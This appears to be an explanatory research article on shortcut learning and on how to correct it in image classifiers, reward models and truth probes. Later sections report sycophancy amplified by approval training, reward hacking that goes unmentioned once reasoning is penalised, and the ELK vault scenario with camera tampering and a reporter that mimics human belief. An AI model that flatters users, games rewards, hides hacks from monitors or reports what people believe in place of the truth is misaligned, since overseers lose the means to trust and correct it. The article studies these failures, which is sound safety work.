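| Method | Where it needs labels for the cue | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nowhere | 74.9 | 98.1 |
| Upweighting early mistakes | Tuning set | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Group DRO | Training set and tuning set | 91.4 | 93.5 |
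| Retraining the last layer | Tuning set, which also trains the layer | 92.9 | 94.2 |

Small differences between the repairs mean little, because ERM's own worst-group accuracy is 63.7, 72.6 and 74.9 percent in the three papers, depending on how the researchers tuned it.

Another approach is to add training pictures instead of weights. The edits that test for a cue, such as replacing grass with sand, can supply them. The original and the edited picture have the same label and differ only in the ground, so a network can't use the ground to get both right. With enough of these pairs, the ground no longer predicts the label.

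Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, produces such pairs automatically. An image generator alters a picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a teacher, ideally a human expert, decides whether the correct label has changed too. In one example, the classifier has learned to associate a bold watermark with smiling. The generator makes the watermark bolder on an unsmiling face, and the classifier predicts "smiling". The teacher sees that the face is still unsmiling, so the method adds the altered picture to the training set with the label "not smiling". If the generator had changed the mouth into a smile, the teacher would have judged the prediction correct, and the method would have discarded the picture.

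The generator finds whatever changes the classifier's output, so nobody has to identify the watermark beforehand. CFKD can therefore work even when the training data contain no exceptions, whereas group DRO and last-layer retraining need some pictures from every group.

### Which repair works best with little data?

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs on nine small datasets, including the tissue pictures from two hospitals. On eight of the datasets, the networks trained on 800 pictures, with only eight in each rare group. The tuning sets had 200 pictures, with two in each rare group.

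Two of the repairs look for the cue inside the network. They take pictures of a single class and compare the network's average internal activity with and without the cue. The difference gives a direction $v$. P-ClArC removes the part of the activity that lies along $v$. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly the output $f$ responds to a change in the activity $a$ along that direction:

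$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two columns are averages over the nine datasets, and the last two are averages over the four groups in two datasets.

| Repair | Average over groups | Worst group | Tissue, one rare group | Ovarian follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 22.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| Retraining the last layer | 68.8 | 35.8 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
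| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average over groups on six of the nine datasets, but the comparison favored it. Delzer and Bender used a network they had trained on balanced data as the teacher instead of a human expert, so CFKD could draw on data that the other repairs did not have. Both have also helped develop CFKD.

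The set-up put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on pictures the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training pictures so that every repair would start from the same data. In most cases this left 32 pictures, which the network had already memorised. It made almost no errors on them, so retraining changed very little. Another task was to tell early follicles from growing ones under a microscope, with size as the surface cue. Here each group had 93 pictures for retraining, and the network initially classified only 81.6 percent of them correctly. This left errors to learn from, and last-layer retraining came second only to CFKD.

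Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage because it was used here to correct a network that already fit its training data. Developers normally use it from the start of training.

On the tissue pictures with one rare group, last-layer retraining did best, while CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the reason, partly because they couldn't judge whether an altered tissue picture was realistic or what its label should be. Changes to a face are easier to check, because anyone can see whether the mouth or the watermark is different.

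The rankings also changed when the labels for the cue came from clusters of heatmaps. On the follicle data, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8 to 68.8 percent, worse than no repair, while P-ClArC rose from 76.6 to 78.3 percent. Worse labels should not improve a repair, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the tiny tuning sets. All nine tasks had two classes and one designated cue, and all the networks were ResNet-18s without pretraining. The rankings could easily differ for large pretrained networks, which are more likely to have the right features already.

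### When nobody knows the cue

If nobody knows which cue to suspect, a developer can train several classifiers that use different features and then find out which one is right. Ordinary training is a poor way to get such a set, because networks with different random seeds tend to use the same easy cue. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes DivDis, a method that trains the classifiers to differ. It needs labelled training pictures and unlabelled pictures from the new conditions.

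Suppose the labelled pictures show only cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled ones show all four combinations. The shape rule and the ground rule give these answers:

| Picture | Shape rule | Ground rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow |

DivDis trains one network with several last layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. The training minimises

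$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i; f_j)$$

where $L(f_i)$ is the error of head $i$ on the labelled pictures. The mutual information $I(f_i; f_j)$ measures how much the answers of one head reveal about the answers of another on the unlabelled pictures. A further term stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled picture.

If the four combinations are equally common, knowing the shape rule's answer doesn't help predict the ground rule's answer, so their mutual information is zero. Two heads that both used shape would have a mutual information of 1 bit. So would a head and its exact opposite, since either answer determines the other. Lee and colleagues therefore don't simply reward disagreement, because two heads could disagree by using the same feature in opposite ways.

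Next, a person labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most. Labelling one cow on sand as "cow" is enough to rule out the ground rule and leave the shape rule. A cow on grass would not help, because both rules answer "cow". If only a tenth of the unlabelled pictures had mismatched ground, someone labelling at random would need to label ten on average to find one.

To test DivDis, Lee and colleagues removed every mismatched picture from the Waterbirds training set. DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels for choosing between them, scored 82.4 percent on the worst group. Using labels to choose between two ordinarily trained networks scored only 36.0 percent, because neither network performed well. In another experiment, DivDis with four labels did better than last-layer retraining with 128. On tissue pictures from a hospital absent from the training data, DivDis scored 90.4 percent, while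 the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled pictures scored 86.7 percent.

The results on celebrity photographs were much weaker. DivDis scored 55.0 percent on the worst group, whereas upweighting early mistakes scored 81.1 percent when researchers tuned it with labels for the cue.

DivDis also depends heavily on the unlabelled pictures. If they show only cows on grass and camels on sand, nothing in them leads two heads that fit the labels to disagree. If the ground still matches the animal in 80 percent of them, the shape rule and the ground rule have a mutual information of about 0.28 bits, and training could favor a less sensible pair of rules with a lower value. The method works best when the cue and the label are unrelated in the unlabelled pictures.

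### Extending an agent's goal

AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has applied a similar idea to the goals of agents. He calls it "model splintering" when features that occurred together in training no longer do so in a new setting, so that a goal defined by them no longer has one clear meaning. "Concept extrapolation" is the task of extending the goal to the new setting as people would want.

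In CoinRun, for example, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level. An agent that kept both as candidate goals could detect that they required different routes on a level where the coin wasn't at the end. It could then ask its developer which goal was meant, or satisfy both by fetching the coin and then going to the end. A classifier that must give a picture one label can't satisfy both candidates in this way.

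Relying on this has several problems. Two goals may conflict, so the agent can't satisfy both. The right goal may not be among the candidates, just as DivDis can't choose a rule that none of its heads has learned. A developer can collect unlabelled pictures before putting a classifier to use, but an agent often reaches new situations through its own actions, and it may have done damage before anyone learns that its candidate goals disagree.

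The developer may also have no answer ready and have to decide, as the craftsmen did with jadeite if LaPorte is right.

### What the repairs cost

Correcting the boundary usually lowers average accuracy, because the surface cue helps on data like the training data. Over four tasks, the average accuracy of Liu and colleagues' method was 4.2 points below the best result on each task. On a collection of online comments, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6 to 70.1 percent but lowered average accuracy from 92.1 to 87.2 percent.

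The value of this trade depends on how common the exceptions will be. Suppose an ordinary network is right on 99 percent of birds with matching backgrounds and 74 percent of those with mismatched backgrounds, while a repaired network is right on 94 percent of both. The repaired network is more accurate overall only if more than a fifth of the birds have mismatched backgrounds. A hospital might still prefer a repaired network when exceptions are rarer than that, if the exceptions are the patients who most need a diagnosis.

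A repair can also leave a network relying on another cue. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites earlier work showing that models which relied less on one shortcut relied more on others. For example, if someone balanced the tissue pictures by hospital, the tint would no longer predict the diagnosis, but the black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue still would. Balancing every cue at once is rarely possible. Ten yes-or-no cues and two labels make 2,048 groups, so with 800 training pictures most of the groups would be empty.

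The need for tuning data that already contain the rare cases is the easiest drawback for developers to overlook. Liu and colleagues' method trains without labels for the cue but uses them to choose its settings. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent, below ERM's 72.6 percent. DivDis was less sensitive to this choice, falling from 85.6 to 81.0 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has labels for the cue should use them to train the network, not just to tune it.

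A few rare cases are not enough for tuning. Suppose a tuning set has two pictures in each of two rare groups, as in most of Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets. A network that has learned nothing about those groups, and gets each picture right half the time, has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If a developer tries 20 settings that each produce such a network, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about 72 percent.

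## What if the people who label can see only the surface?

The repairs for cows and camels rely on labellers who can recognise a cow on sand. But whether a statement is true, a request harmful or an answer good can depend on facts the labellers don't have, so they judge by signs such as a confident tone or a familiar-sounding claim.

Suppose people label 1,000 statements as true or false and get 970 right. A rule that follows the truth disagrees with 30 of the labels, while a rule that predicts what people believe agrees with all 1,000, so ERM favors the second rule. Adding pictures of cows on sand would help a network learn to recognize the animal because those pictures are labeled correctly, but adding more statements that people get wrong would move it further from the truth. Removing the 30 mislabeled statements would only make the two rules fit the labels equally well. Doctors can settle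 some cases with a biopsy, but most questions that people ask a language model have no equivalent test.

### Learning what people approve of

Many developers train a reward model to score answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train a language model to write answers that score highly. The scores predict approval, and people may approve of an answer because it is long or agrees with them.

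Length is the easier cue to correct because people sometimes prefer the shorter answer, which contradicts the cue. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test of 1,000 pairs in which people rejected the answer that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An older model favored padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalized it, so a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activity, much as P-ClArC does, narrowed these score gaps without lowering accuracy.

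The bias toward agreeing with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model gave the right answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then scored the user's wrong answer above the right one on 24 to 63 percent of the questions. Removing a direction for agreement did not solve the problem, because doing so also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other harmful effects.

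Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a modest bias in the scores can grow. They wrote prompts in which the user states a false belief, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, agreement had the higher average score. Training for high scores then changes the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ to

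$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time, and agreeing answers score exactly 1 point more than correcting ones. With $\beta = 1$ it agrees 54 percent of the time, and with $\beta = 2$ it agrees 76 percent of the time. On prompts where correction scores higher, the same pressure makes agreement rarer. Shapira and colleagues found both effects when they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score.

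They trace the bias to the people who compare the answers. A rater may share the user's mistake, or may find an agreeing answer more supportive. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1 point would hold agreement at 30 percent. To apply the penalty, though, the developer has to know which beliefs are false.

People can detect some failures without knowing how good a text really is. For example, something is wrong if a model rates a text higher after the user says they like it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds rewards from explicit criteria, so that a developer can penalise this kind of flattery directly. Stronger penalties reduced the flattery, even on types of text absent from training, but the user's opinion still had some effect, partly because the grading was imprecise.

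*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one cue in a reward model can shift the pressure to another, as with other shortcuts. Confidence could be one such cue. In Fein and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

A penalty may remove the sign of a fault but leave the fault in place. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, a penalty on a model's written reasoning reduced open mention of reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) by 61 percent, but the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

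### Two reporters that fit every label

Better labels would help with all of this, but even perfect ones might not be enough. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The system then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

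Some actions would tamper with the camera to make the footage look good. If a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, the predictor must somehow represent that picture to predict what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, and ask how to train a second network, the reporter, to extract it. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply training labels for simple cases, where they are sure what happened.

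They describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to predict what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
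| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | Gone | Still there | Still there |

The two reporters give the same answer in every case that people can judge, just as the coin and the right-hand end of the level coincided in CoinRun. If a case like the last one gets into the training data, training on its label favors the simulator.

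A developer could try to get correct labels for harder cases, for example by having one person operate the vault, deliberately fool another person who watches the footage, and then supply the label. This rules out a reporter that simulates the person watching, but not one that checks for every trick a human could think of. AI assistants might teach people about further tricks, but Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could simulate these better-informed people too. That reporter would still fail if the predictor's plan used something about the world that even they did not understand, and teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more resources than training the predictor did.

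### Why simple penalties do not separate them

Since the labels cannot be used to tell the reporters apart, Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing a reporter based on how it works. For each penalty, they look for a case in which training would still favor the human simulator.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favor the translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
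| Complexity | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translation gets more complex as the predictor grows, while human reasoning stays the same size |
| Computation time | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human conclusions may be quick to compute in the training cases |
| Use of late steps in the predictor's computation | The theft comes before the footage that shows it | It may be clear that no one will notice a theft before it is clear whether one will happen |
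| Working with many different predictors | A simulator needs only the footage, which many predictors represent alike | A simulator can check for its own predictor and give nonsense answers for any other |
| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only where people could detect it | A reporter can choose its answers to look consistent |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a simulator that sees only innocent footage will keep giving the same answer. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would think possible. Its answers vary more but are no more accurate.

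So far these counterexamples involve only hypothetical networks, so they don't establish which reporter training would usually find. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want one that still works for systems far more capable than people. A penalty that fails this standard might still work for most real networks. Christiano and colleagues also leave open the possibility that, if the training questions required enough hard inference, answering them by translating might take the least computation, especially with an added penalty for inconsistency.

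### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels cause the trouble, another option is to do without them. Burns and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. The researcher takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes one copy that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". The probe gives each copy a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. These should add up to 1, and they should not both sit at one half. The training therefore minimises

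$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

No label appears in this formula. The hope was that few features of a model's internal state other than its knowledge would satisfy it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can bring the loss to zero. Take a feature $h$ that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The first term becomes $(h - h)^2 = 0$. The second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

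The proof does not show that training will find such a feature, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They asked language models whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without these words, but accuracy fell to 50 percent, the level of guessing, when the words were added. The other two methods separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and so did contrast-consistent search in many of its runs.

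In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is close to the human simulator, since the probe predicts what somebody believes. However, the researchers had made Alice's opinion very prominent, and an instruction-tuned model gave as clear a result only when her opinion was repeated several times. The experiments show that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which can be the truth when no other feature competes with it.

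### Do truth probes carry over to new material?

Researchers can train a probe for truth directly on statements that people can check and label, then test it on other material. Results conflict on how well such probes transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports good transfer. Probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports poor transfer between tasks and concludes that models represent truthfulness differently in each.

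Part of the answer depends on which layer of the network the probe is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers, a probe at layer 4 was almost perfect on the plain statements, but probes at layers 4 to 10 misclassified nearly all the negated ones. A probe that detected whether a city and a country go together, and ignored the word "not", would make the same errors. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well. Transfer weakened again when checking a statement took several steps, such as counting cities or working through a sum.

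How well a probe works also depends on the kind of falsehood. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built sets of true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But these probes did little better than chance (AUC about 0.55) on answers that the model had changed to match a user's stated opinion. A probe trained on all the types together, including these answers, did well on all of them.

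Failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a general representation of truth, because training on narrower data may have failed to find it. A developer can also collect examples of flattery without knowing the right answers, by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion and checking whether the model's answer changes. But a changed answer may not always be a lie. The users in this test claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and a model might treat an expert's opinion as evidence.

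Training for approval seems to make the problem worse. In the same Llama model, a probe trained on factual statements transferred better to flattering answers before chat training (AUC 0.74) than after it (0.62). Ying and colleagues also found that pushing the model's activity along the most general truth direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing it along more specialised directions improved them. So a probe can detect a general signal that the model may not use when it answers.

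### Is truth the simpler rule?

Even when the labels fit the truth and the labelers' beliefs equally well, a model might learn to report the truth if that is easier to learn. A model that predicts the world well already has to represent many facts about it, and a reporter that reads them off could be simpler than one that also models human error. Networks tend to learn simple rules first, so this hope is reasonable. The probe results give it some support, because a single direction in the middle layers can separate true from false statements on many subjects.

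However, people knew whether the statements in these tests were true. A probe that tracked what a well-informed person believes would have passed every test, so we can't use good transfer to tell it apart from a probe that tracks the truth.

Wrong labels also weaken the advantage of simplicity. Marty and colleagues' comparison of message lengths eventually favored the shape of the cow over the ground. Here it eventually favors a rule that predicts what people believe over a simpler rule that predicts the truth, because the belief rule fits every label. With the same figures as for the cows, this happens after about 35,000 labels if people mislabel 5 percent of statements, and after about 124,000 if they mislabel 1 percent. Real training may not follow this arithmetic closely, but it suggests that a small set of labels that people are sure of could be safer than a large set of doubtful ones.

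None of this helps if reporting what people believe is a simpler rule than reporting what is true. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so what people believe may be at least as easy to extract as what is true. In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, human beliefs also become easier to extract, relative to the truth, as the predictor's model of the world grows more complex.

Researchers could test the hope with facts that the labellers don't know. For example, people could label skin lesions from photographs alone, and the researchers could then compare the answers of a network trained on those labels with biopsy results. The informative cases would be the lesions that nearly all the labellers get wrong in the same way. Beating the average labeller overall would not be enough, because any rule that smooths out random mistakes would do that.
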